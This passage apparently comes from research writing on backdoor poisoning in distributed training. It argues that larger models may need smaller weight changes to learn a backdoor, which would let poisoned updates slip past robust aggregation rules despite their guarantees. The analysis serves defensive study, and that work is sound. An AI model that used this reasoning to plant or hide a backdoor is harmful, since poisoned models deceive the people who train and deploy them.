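Size could therefore still favor the attacker in a way the bounds don't cover. If a larger model needs a smaller weight change to learn a backdoor, relative to the ordinary spread of honest updates, then even a rule with a perfect guarantee would protect it less. This is plausible because larger models often learn more from the same poisoned examples in central training, but a model that learns from fewer examples doesn't necessarily need a smaller weight change.
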